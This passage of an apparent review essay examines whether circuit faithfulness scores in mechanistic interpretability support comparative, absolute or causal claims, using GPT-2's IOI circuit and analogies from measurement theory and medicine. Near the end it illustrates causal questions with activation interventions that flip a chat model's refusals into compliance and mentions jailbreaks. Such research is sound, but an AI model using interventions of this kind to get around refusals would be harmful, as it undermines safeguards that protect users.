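# Validity of Proxy Metrics for Causal and Absolute Claims in Mechanistic Interpretability

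## Circuits, interventions and the scores that grade them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. Training sets the network's weights, and nobody writes down the algorithm it runs, so researchers have to reverse-engineer it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, divides this work into three steps: break the network into components, propose what each component does, and test the proposal.

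The test usually yields a score. This score is a proxy metric, a quantity researchers measure in place of one they can't measure directly, which here is the explanation's correctness. How they compute the score strongly affects whether a good one justifies calling the explanation correct or saying that it identifies the cause of a behaviour.

### A network as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. In each layer, two kinds of components add to these vectors. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. After the final layer, the model turns the last position's vector into a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts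 the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Each component adds its output to the running vector, so later components receive the sum of the earlier outputs. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a directed graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output enters another's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with only 12 layers of 12 heads each. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning a subset of the nodes or edges, that a researcher proposes as responsible for one behaviour.

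The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated these sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time.

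A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred, and previous token heads and induction heads detect this by another route. S-inhibition heads pass the result on and steer attention away from "John". Three name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The other ten heads are two negative name movers, which push against the right answer, and eight backup name movers, which ordinarily do little. The backup name movers take over the copying when the regular name movers are switched off.

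### Removing a signal and swapping a signal

Ablation replaces a component's output so that it no longer carries the information under study. Researchers mostly use three kinds of replacement. Zero ablation inserts zeros. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, so inserting zeros can disrupt much more than the task, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. Mean ablation inserts the component's average over a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they share. Resample ablation inserts the component's value from one other prompt.

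The choice of reference prompts affects how much damage an ablation appears to do. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". In ordinary IOI sentences, one name always occurs twice. If they had averaged over those instead, the ablation would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, and removing the heads that detect repetition would have looked less harmful than it is.

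Resample ablation is one use of a wider technique, activation patching, which copies an internal signal from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a procedure that comes down to this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance in which of two people gives the drink.
2. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
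3. Run the model on the destination prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
4. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run on the destination prompt, then repeat for the next component.

Wang and colleagues did this with the four S-inhibition heads. They took the heads' outputs from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles and inserted them into the original sentences. Before the patch, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong, repeated name by 3.55 on average. Afterwards the difference was −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name about as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

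Patching corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy example that neither test can replace the other. Suppose component C produces the answer only when A and B both supply the right signal. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two signals, noising A alone doesn't change the answer, because B still supplies the right one.

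A null result is therefore weak evidence that the relevant information sits elsewhere. In the first toy circuit, A carries half of that information, yet patching it into the corrupted run does nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, states too strongly that if the patched output stays the same, the relevant information is elsewhere. The second arrangement also occurs in real models. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated.

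### From an output to a percentage

To grade a circuit, researchers run it alone, which in practice means running the whole model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Hanna and colleagues write the rule for edges. Let *z* be the output of an earlier node *u* during the run, *z′* its output on a corrupted prompt, and *i* a switch that is 1 if the edge from *u* to *v* belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Node *v* then receives

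Σ [ *i* · *z* + (1 − *i*) · *z′* ],

summed over all edges into *v*. With every switch at 1 this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and with every switch at 0 it is the model on the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run in this way, reproduces the full model's output.

One measure of closeness is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here logit("Mary") − logit("John"). Under softmax, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. GPT-2 Small's average on the IOI task was 3.56, and on a single prompt a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure leaves out all other words, which can be a large omission. GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*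 (2026) put its accuracy on the task at only 79.7%, presumably because some third word often has the highest logit.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole output instead. If *p* is the full model's distribution over next tokens and *q* the circuit's, then

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) · log( *p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*) ),

with the sum running over all tokens *t*. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so here a lower number is better. An invented case brings out the contrast with the logit difference. Let the full model give "Mary" a probability of 0.49, "John" 0.014, and all other words together 0.496. Let a circuit halve the first two, to 0.245 and 0.007, and spread the rest over the other words in their old proportions. The logit difference has not moved at all, since the ratio of the names is still 35 to 1, yet the KL divergence is about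 0.15 (in natural logarithms).

Logit difference and KL divergence both have weaknesses. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add to logits roughly linearly and researchers can choose the contrast relevant to the task. They also warn that a patch that only damages the model can raise the logit difference by lowering the logit of a wrong answer that had ranked first. KL divergence penalises every deviation in the output, including many unrelated to the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) nevertheless defines faithfulness as KL divergence at the last position of the prompt, so a higher "faithfulness" score can indicate a closer match to the model in one paper and a poorer match in another.

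To compare tasks with different scales, researchers usually normalise. Write *F* for the average score on the task, *M* for the full model, *C* for the circuit and ∅ for the model with everything ablated. Then

normalised faithfulness = ( *F*(*C*) − *F*(∅) ) / ( *F*(*M*) − *F*(∅) ).

A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than total ablation. Hanna and colleagues use this score with corrupted prompts, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it with mean ablation.

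The IOI figure is a plain ratio with nothing subtracted. Wang and colleagues reported a gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the full model, which scores 3.56. The circuit therefore scores 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10, and 3.10 / 3.56 is 87%. They give no score for the fully ablated model, *F*(∅), but it should be near zero. Only attention heads carry information between positions, so when every head is set to its average output, nothing about "Mary" or "John" reaches the end of the sentence. Because the names are assigned to the two roles at random, neither role can score higher on average. The normalised value is then (3.10 − 0) / (3.56 − 0), which is also 0.87.

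On other tasks, the baseline can make normalised faithfulness misleading. For a gender-bias task, Hanna and colleagues used corrupted prompts that lead the model to the *opposite* pronoun, which makes the baseline negative. If, for example, the full model scores +2 and total ablation gives −2, a circuit that scores 0 has a normalised faithfulness of (0 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the circuit gives both pronouns equal odds, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from "50% faithful".

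### What 87% leaves open

In addition to faithfulness, Wang and colleagues asked for completeness, meaning that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimality, meaning that every part of the circuit is needed. They measured completeness by checking whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after further knockouts, whereas *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) removes the circuit from the model and measures how well the remainder does the task.

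Their paper reports enough numbers to show why faithfulness had to be paired with other criteria. It scores both the 26-head circuit and a naive 13-head circuit that leaves out the negative and backup name movers. An appendix on minimality also gives the 26-head circuit's score with both negative name movers removed. The percentages below are calculated from the printed values.

| What runs | Average logit difference | Share of the full model's | Distance from the full model |
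|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.56 | 100% | 0 |
| Circuit of 26 heads | 3.10 | 87% | 0.46 |
| Same circuit without the two negative name movers | 4.07 | 114% | 0.51 |
| Naive circuit of 13 heads | 3.46 or 3.66 | 97% or 103% | 0.1 |

Leaving out two heads that the model uses raises the circuit from 87% to 114% of the full model's performance. That is an improvement if the aim is a higher score, but a slight loss if the aim is to match the model, because 114% is slightly farther from 100%. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a separate score for each aim. The circuit performance ratio, where higher is better, suits a search for the parts that help a model do well. The circuit-model distance, where zero is best, suits an explanation of everything the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance.

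In the last row, the naive circuit scores better on distance than the one Wang and colleagues proposed, even though they could more easily show that the naive circuit is incomplete.

All of these numbers come from a single protocol. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit under other reasonable protocols in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, and some of their results were far from 87%.

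### Three claims that one number may have to carry

Suppose a paper reports faithfulness scores of 0.87 for circuit A and 0.80 for circuit B. Readers may take this as evidence that A is more faithful than B, that A is a correct account of the model's behavior, or that A is the cause of that behavior.

"A is more faithful than B" is a relative claim. Faithfulness scores support it directly if they come from the same model, prompts, ablation and output measure. The circuits must also be the same size, or the comparison must account for size, because a larger circuit leaves more of the model intact and tends to score higher for that reason alone. *MechRL* (2026) compares circuits at equal faithfulness and prefers the smaller. Beating chance is also a relative result. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* outscored 100 random sets of edges of their own size, but a circuit that is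 only partly right could do so too.

The relative claim does not imply that the more faithful circuit is the *better explanation*. The naive IOI circuit already gives some reason to doubt this. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) held the prompts and intervention fixed and found misranking, where a score ranks the worse of two circuits higher, under KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference.

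An absolute claim, such as "A is a correct account", is about how correct or complete an explanation is in itself, without comparison to B. It isn't obvious what 0.87 means for such a claim, because nobody has established a value above which a circuit counts as correct. The table also gives reason not to read 87% as "87% of the mechanism". The score covers less than people tend to assume, because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running. They therefore scored 26 heads plus all the model's MLPs, and left the MLPs' part in the task to future work. In a separate test, knocking out all MLPs after the first layer turned the logit difference negative, to −1.1.

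A faithfulness score also doesn't test the explanation of what each head does. It depends on *which* heads a circuit contains, so the circuit would still score 87% if the labels "duplicate token head" and "name mover head" were swapped. Other experiments have to support the labels. For example, Wang and colleagues tested whether name mover heads copy names, and found the input name among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They say they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

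To call a component or mechanism "the cause" of a behaviour is to claim that it produces the behaviour and does not merely accompany it. Ablation and patching are interventions, so they give stronger evidence of causation than any correlation between a head's activity and the output. When patching the S-inhibition heads reversed the answer, it showed that those heads' outputs made the difference on those sentences and with those replacement values. Much more evidence is needed to show that a circuit is "the mechanism by which the model answers". A faithfulness test intervenes on everything outside the circuit, which leaves the rest of the network in a condition that never occurs in ordinary use. The circuit more or less suffices under that condition, but this does not show that each part of it produces the answer when the model runs undisturbed. Wang and colleagues say that the eight backup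 name movers, nearly a third of the circuit, ordinarily do not. The test also does not show that nothing else would have produced the answer, so calling the circuit the only cause requires separate evidence.

### Why correctness needs a proxy at all

Researchers can't grade an explanation of a trained language model directly, by comparing it with the truth, because nobody has the truth in a usable form. They can read every weight, but the weights are what need explaining. The full network is a perfectly faithful and complete account of itself, but it explains nothing. Researchers want a much shorter description that keeps whatever matters, and nobody has a list of what matters in GPT-2 Small.

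*MechRL* acknowledges that a circuit can reach high faithfulness and still be an artefact of the search that optimised for it. One of its checks is whether the circuit contains the heads that human analysts had published for the same behaviour, and it treats recovering them as a sign of the real mechanism. Such agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent evidence, because the published circuit is itself a hypothesis based on the same kind of scores. Hanna and colleagues also found that circuits with high overlap with a reference circuit were not always faithful.

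Sharkey and colleagues regret that the field has commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they note that it is hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. Researchers do know the right answer for networks that they compile from a short program or train to follow a structure fixed in advance. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, includes one such model because computing completeness is impractical without knowing which components are causally relevant. The benchmark has no automated completeness score for the ordinary language models it includes.

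## What a comparison between matched explanations can establish

Researchers can't observe how correct a circuit is, but they can work out what its score would tell them under different assumptions about the score's errors. A simple way to do this is to write the score as a sum:

*P*(*e*, *c*) = *T*(*e*) + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*e*, *c*) + noise.

The explanation is *e*, and *c* is the measurement conditions (the model, prompts, kind of ablation and output measure). *P* is the proxy score. *T* is the explanation's true quality, expressed as a number although there is no agreed way to assign one. The term *b* is a bias that the conditions add to every explanation's score, and *g* is a bias specific to one explanation under those conditions. Noise is the random variation from sampling prompts.

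Wang and colleagues left every MLP running when they scored the IOI circuit, which would have improved the score of any set of attention heads they chose. The improvement that all sets share belongs to *b*, and any extra improvement that some sets get belongs to *g*.

In a matched comparison, circuits A and B share the same *c*, so subtracting one score from the other removes *b*:

*P*(A, *c*) − *P*(B, *c*) = [ *T*(A) − *T*(B) ] + [ *g*(A, *c*) − *g*(B, *c*) ] + noise.

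Suppose A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.84. The table shows what these scores imply under two assumptions about *g*, with *b* at 0.30 and no noise in both cases.

| Assumption | Circuit | Score | *b* | *g* | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No individual bias | A | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.62 |
| No individual bias | B | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Individual bias | A | 0.92 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.52 |
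| Individual bias | B | 0.84 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.59 |

With no individual bias, A is better than B by 0.08, which matches the gap between their scores, but both scores are 0.30 too high. A researcher who sees only the two scores can't correct them, because any other value of *b* would fit just as well. With the individual biases in the lower rows, B is the better circuit even though A scores higher. The scores misrank the pair whenever *g*(A) exceeds *g*(B) by more than the observed gap of 0.08.

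### Where an individual bias comes from

Matching circuits for size removes one source of *g* but not the others. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found misranking among circuits of equal size and attributes part of it to "context distortion". Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs that its own parts receive, and some circuits happen to work better than others on the changed inputs.

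Searching for circuits can make this worse. An algorithm that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score selects for high *T*, but also for high *g* and favourable noise, so the winner's *g* is likely to be above average. A circuit that a human analyst proposed for other reasons has not been selected this way, so comparing the two on the score that guided the search favours the algorithm's circuit. Testing both on fresh prompts removes the advantage from noise, but not the advantage from *g* if the ablation and the output measure stay the same.

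Researchers can look for *g* by repeating the comparison under other conditions. If A wins with resample ablation but loses with mean ablation, individual bias or noise affected at least one of the results. Agreement is less informative, because a bias that favours A under every available ablation would produce the same results as higher quality.

### The same split in the testing of people

Statisticians who study tests of human performance have worked out this decomposition in detail and call it generalizability theory. *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) explains it with invented data in which several judges time soldiers loading and unloading a revolver on two occasions. If one judge records slower times for every soldier by the same amount, the times change but the soldiers' ranking does not. If the judge records slower times only for certain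 soldiers, the ranking can change too.

In this theory, what counts as error therefore depends on how the same measurements are used. For a relative decision, such as which soldier is faster, only interactions between the soldier and the conditions count, and these correspond to *g* and noise. For an absolute decision, the general effects of judges and occasions also count, and these correspond to *b*. Shavelson's example of an absolute decision is the written driving test, which a candidate passes or fails based on the number of wrong answers, regardless of how other candidates did.

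Two coefficients express the difference. Let *σ*²(person) be the variance between people that the test is meant to capture. Then

relative coefficient = *σ*²(person) / [ *σ*²(person) + relative error ],

absolute coefficient = *σ*²(person) / [ *σ*²(person) + absolute error ].

In one of Shavelson's datasets, the variance between soldiers is 42.30. The interactions with soldiers and the residual add up to 56.10, and the effects of judges and occasions alone add another 39.15. For a single judge on a single occasion, the relative coefficient is therefore 0.43 and the absolute coefficient is 0.31. The gap is smaller in an example from the National Council on Measurement in Education's teaching slides, *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), where the same scores have a relative coefficient of 0.74 and an absolute coefficient of 0.68. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the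 rater more than the patient* (2026) applies both coefficients to language models that rate patients, with model, prompt template and answer format taking the place of judges and occasions.

Interpretability researchers could score a set of circuits under several ablations and prompt sets and compute the same two numbers. This would show how much a score depends on the protocol, but not whether the score is right, because the theory estimates a person's average score over all the conditions that the tester regards as acceptable. Every common ablation replaces normal signals with abnormal ones, and if that inflates a circuit's score each time, the average will be inflated too.

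### Order, intervals and levels

The sum at the start of this section assumes that a unit of true quality always adds a unit of score, which may not be true. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by which transformations of their numbers preserve what the numbers represent. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any transformation that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only transformations of the form *x′* = *ax* + *b* with *a* positive, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The zero of an interval scale is a convention, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

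Applied to proxy scores, this gives three grades of validity. A score has ordinal validity if the better explanation always scores higher. It has interval validity if equal differences in quality also produce equal differences in score. It has calibrated validity if the number itself is right, within a stated error, so that 0.62 means a quality of 0.62. (Stevens's strictest class, the ratio scale, fixes the zero but leaves the unit free. Calibration fixes both.)

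Take three explanations with true qualities of 0.20, 0.54 and 0.62, and pass them through three increasing functions.

| Score | Worst | Middle | Best | Gap from worst to middle | Gap from middle to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality *T* | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| *T* + 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| *T* squared | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Square root of *T* | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

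All four rows rank the explanations identically. Adding 0.30 changes every score but not the differences between them. Squaring the scores or taking their square root changes the differences too, so a researcher who had only the squared scores would underestimate how much larger the first improvement was than the second. All four rows would pass a test that checks only whether a score ranks explanations correctly, and so would any other increasing function of the original score.

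Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's scheme to decide which statistics are allowed. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores, though strictly improper, often leads to fruitful results. The argument here relies only on a narrow part of the scheme, that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence if it changes under a transformation the evidence can't rule out.

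Work on explanations of individual predictions already treats faithfulness this way. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrite existing criteria in a common form and accept a rewritten version if it equals the original up to a positive rescaling and a shift. The scale and shift may depend on the model's score and the input, but not on the explanation. The rewritten criteria therefore preserve rankings of explanations for the same input, but may not preserve levels or comparisons of levels between inputs.

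Shanklin and colleagues also show that two criteria, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite ways. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's confidence remains when the input contains only the words that an explanation picks out. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence is lost when those words are deleted. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, not to errors in measuring one fixed quantity. On that view, *T* is not a single number either, and a ranking always needs to be reported with the criterion that produced it.

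### Why a score from 0 to 1 is not thereby calibrated

The scale of normalised faithfulness depends on the researcher's protocol, because both endpoints, 0 for total ablation and 1 for the full model, come from running the model under that protocol. Suppose the full model's average logit difference is 3.5 and the circuit's is 3.0. If the fully ablated model scores 0, normalised faithfulness is 3.0 / 3.5, or 0.86. If the corrupted prompts push the ablated model to −2, it is 5.0 / 5.5, or 0.91. If the ablation leaves some information about the answer and the ablated model scores 1.5, it is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75. In practice, changing the ablation would also change the circuit's score, because the rest of the model is ablated when the circuit runs. The upper endpoint depends on the prompts and the output measure.

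Within a single protocol, normalising faithfulness scores is a transformation of the form *ax* + *b*, so it can't change their ranking. It also can't turn an interval scale into a calibrated one. Normalised faithfulness, like Celsius, is defined by two conventional points, but everyone uses the same two for Celsius, while those for faithfulness can differ between protocols. Neither endpoint of normalised faithfulness is a level of correctness, since a circuit could score 1 by a different computation from the model's.

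Absolute scores can also change with the measurement method, even when the material being measured stays the same. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examined chain-of-thought faithfulness, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what led to its answer. The measured rate ranged from 69.7% to 82.6% depending on how strict the classifier was, and the paper recommends reporting such a range instead of a single figure.

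### The best of a bad lot

Even in a perfect ranking of explanations, the top one may be wrong. The same problem arises for inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that scientists can only choose among the hypotheses somebody has thought of, so the winner may be the best of a bad lot. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven et al., 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, restates this as a missing premise. Even if the best explanation of the evidence were generally true, one would still need a reason to think that it is among the candidates.

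The worked example shows that a bad lot of explanations can still score highly. If the scores stay at 0.92 and 0.84 and *g* stays at zero, but *b* is 0.80, the true qualities are 0.12 and 0.04. A is still better than B by 0.08, but both are poor.

This is a concern for circuit research because GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges allow 2 to the power of 32,491 possible circuits, and no search examines more than a minute fraction of them. A larger search might not help. If whole attention heads are the wrong units for describing some behaviour, every candidate built from whole heads has the same defect, and comparing those candidates won't reveal it.

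Philosophers have answered van Fraassen in several ways, and some of the answers apply to circuits better than others. According to *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Peter Lipton argued that any comparative evaluation can be turned into an absolute one. One way is to compare a hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true. We can't make that comparison with a faithfulness score, because "some other circuit is responsible" doesn't specify a circuit to run.

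Lipton also argued that people who can reliably identify the best hypothesis in a set must already be disposed to come up with true ones. This argument has some force for scientists who use extensive background knowledge to rank theories. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds it unconvincing even for them, although he rejects van Fraassen's argument on other grounds. Lipton's argument has much less force for a formula that ranks circuits by KL divergence, because this ranking requires no knowledge of how language models work.

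Other defenders have changed the rule. Schupbach reports in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations* (2023) that many now accept the best explanation only if it is also "sufficiently good", a restriction he thinks makes the rule far too narrow. In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (2024), Davey would allow the inference only once people have justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which puts it late in an inquiry. Either change may rescue the inference, but both require something that the comparison doesn't supply. "Sufficiently good" is an absolute standard, and a researcher needs a calibrated score or other evidence to apply it.

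### Known cases as anchors

A more practical reply is to include a known-correct explanation in the comparison. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* did this with small models built to contain a given mechanism, and compared the reference circuit with altered versions of the same size. If the score ranks a worse circuit above the reference, the researcher knows the ranking is wrong. If it ranks the reference first, that is evidence for ordinal validity on that model, but the validity can be partial. On one task, the score always ranked the reference first but misranked some of the other circuits.

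Known cases can also supply levels. Suppose that, under one protocol, an explanation known to be correct (*T* = 1) scores 0.98 and one known to be worthless (*T* = 0) scores 0.30. If the relation between quality and score is a straight line, then

*T* = ( *P* − 0.30 ) / ( 0.98 − 0.30 ).

A score of 0.92 now corresponds to a quality of 0.91, and a score of 0.84 to a quality of 0.79. The original example had the same bias of 0.30 but gave qualities of 0.62 and 0.54, because it assumed a slope of 1, under which a perfect explanation would score 1.30. Estimating both a shift and a slope requires at least two anchors, and checking whether the relationship is linear requires at least a third.

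These anchors are explanations of known quality, whereas the endpoints of normalised faithfulness are only the outputs of runs. The anchors apply to GPT-2 Small only if the bias and slope are the same there as in the small models, and a matched comparison within GPT-2 Small provides no evidence of whether they are.

### What other fields ask of a proxy

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that replaces a slower or rarer outcome in a trial, as blood pressure may replace strokes. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which, as Amudala recounts in *PROXIMA* (2026), a treatment's effect on the surrogate can substitute for its effect on the true endpoint. The most demanding condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. With *Y* for the true outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment,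 it requires

*p*( *Y* | *S*, *Z* ) = *p*( *Y* | *S* ),

so that once doctors know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient had tells them nothing more about the outcome. Correlation is not enough for this. Patients with lower blood pressure may have fewer strokes in general, while a particular drug lowers blood pressure and does harm by another route.

For circuits, *S* would be the faithfulness score, *Y* the circuit's correctness and *Z* the way researchers arrived at the circuit. The condition requires that two circuits with a score of 0.92 are equally likely to be correct, even if an algorithm optimised only one of them for that score. This is doubtful because selection favours high *g*.

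Prentice's conditions concern whether a treatment has an effect, so a surrogate can satisfy them and still be a poor guide to the size of the effect. Statisticians who validate proxies for online experiments distinguish these two uses. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that Meta uses to check quick measurements against the slow outcomes they replace. The package tests discrimination, or whether the proxy puts cases in the right order, separately from calibration, which for a predicted probability is whether it matches the observed frequency. A proxy can have one without the other. For example, a score that always equals *T* + 0.30 correlates perfectly with *T* and orders every pair correctly, but every level is 0.30 too high. Darmon and colleagues can correct systematic bias or miscalibration after the fact, but they recommend replacing or retraining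 a proxy that discriminates poorly.

One of their corrections shows what such a repair takes. They compute

corrected average = proxy average over all cases + ( true average − proxy average, both over the labelled cases ),

where the labelled cases are those for which they also have the true outcome. In the first version of the worked example, the proxy average is 0.88. If labelled circuits scored 0.30 too high on average, the corrected average is 0.58, which is right. It doesn't repair the score of any single circuit with its own *g*, and without labelled cases there is nothing to put in the brackets.

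Two of Meta's applications are relevant to the difference between relative and absolute use. Darmon and colleagues altered the published figures for confidentiality but say that the conclusions hold. In one application, a model predicted an outcome that takes more than 60 days to arrive. Over 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted and actual effects had an *R*² of 0.82 and a slope of 0.98, and they agreed in direction 23 times. Predictions for held-out cases were still off by 0.84 on average, about twice the typical standard error. The team approved the proxy for deciding whether an effect was positive, but not for measuring its size. A user may need to know only the direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a pragmatic view of interpretability under which success at well-chosen proxy tasks is enough.

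In the other application, a proxy for detecting scam accounts agreed strongly with expert reviewers on accounts they had labelled from a review queue full of suspicious content. When Darmon and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the proxy caught only 17.3% of the scams, and they rejected it. A faithfulness score validated on small constructed models could fail in the same way.

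Agreement about direction can also be weak evidence for a proxy. Amudala divided a large advertising dataset into 50 simulated experiments and found proxies whose effects had the same sign as the long-term effect in all 50, even though the best of them had a correlation of only 0.42 with it. But the long-term effect was positive in every experiment, so a rule that always predicted "positive" would have done equally well.

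Validation of faithfulness metrics has so far often tested only whether a metric ranks explanations correctly. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) measure diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which a metric gives the more faithful explanation the higher score. They edited language models so that two versions gave the same answer for different reasons, then scored an explanation that fitted one version against an explanation that fitted the other. The metrics they tested, which grade explanations that models write in words, often did no better than chance. Even a diagnosticity of 100% would have established only ordinal validity, because diagnosticity is the same whether the two explanations score 0.92 and 0.84 or 0.12 and 0.04.

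To support absolute use of a score, researchers would need a set of explanations whose quality they know independently of the score. They would report the average error, the spread of the errors, and the slope between score and quality, as well as the share of pairs the score ranks correctly. The cases would have to resemble those on which people mean to rely on the score, including in how the explanations were found. They would also have to come from several models, since Darmon and colleagues treat any check of stability across fewer than five settings as unreliable. According to Amudala, Netflix could evaluate its proxies on 1,098 test arms from 200 experiments because it eventually observed the long-term outcomes. Researchers studying a circuit in an ordinary language model never get such an outcome. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which faces the same obstacle with explanations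 of model behaviour, recommends building test questions that have known answers and the same form as the real ones. It adds that such a test is only as good as its overlap with the intended uses.

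## From an intervention effect to a claim about the mechanism

Even a perfect faithfulness score only measures the effect of an intervention, and two different mechanisms can respond to the same intervention in the same way. To infer the mechanism from the effect, researchers need either an experiment in which the rival mechanisms would behave differently or an assumption that rules out the rivals.

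### Three kinds of causal question

Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rungs with refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request.

On the rung of association, researchers label prompts by whether the model refused (*y* = 1) or complied (*y* = 0). They record the activations *h* at one layer and check whether *h* helps to predict *y*:

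*p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*).

If it does, they can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not yet that the layer computes refusal. For example, an earlier layer might respond to violent words and influence both *h* and the refusal by separate routes.

On the rung of intervention, they overwrite *h* with a chosen value *h̃*, let the rest of the model run, and compare

*p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) with *p*(*y*),

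where "do" marks a value that the researcher sets instead of observing. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism. Nor does it show that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

A counterfactual question is about a single case. For example, after a model complies with a harmful request, researchers might ask which change to its activations would have made it refuse. The answer for that run may not hold for other prompts.

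Evidence from one rung is not enough to answer questions on the next. Suppose an intervention turns 30 refusals into compliance and 30 cases of compliance into refusals. The average effect on the refusal rate is zero, even though the intervention reversed the model's decision on 60 prompts.

A researcher can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else initially identical, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments. Joshi and colleagues still consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Part of the difficulty is that someone has to specify what stays fixed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, backup heads limited the fall in the logit difference to 5%. It would presumably have fallen further with the backup heads frozen at their usual outputs. Either result could be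 the answer to "what would the model have done without its name movers?"

Counterfactuals about concepts are even harder to evaluate. To find out what the model would have done if it had recognised a request as harmful, researchers must already know which activations represent that recognition, which is often what the experiment was supposed to discover.

### What the evidence can and cannot tell apart

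Joshi and colleagues use three terms from causal inference to describe the gap between evidence and claim. One is the *estimand*, the quantity that would answer the question if researchers could compute it exactly. The estimand for a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, is decodability, while for patching it is the change in output when someone alters the activations.

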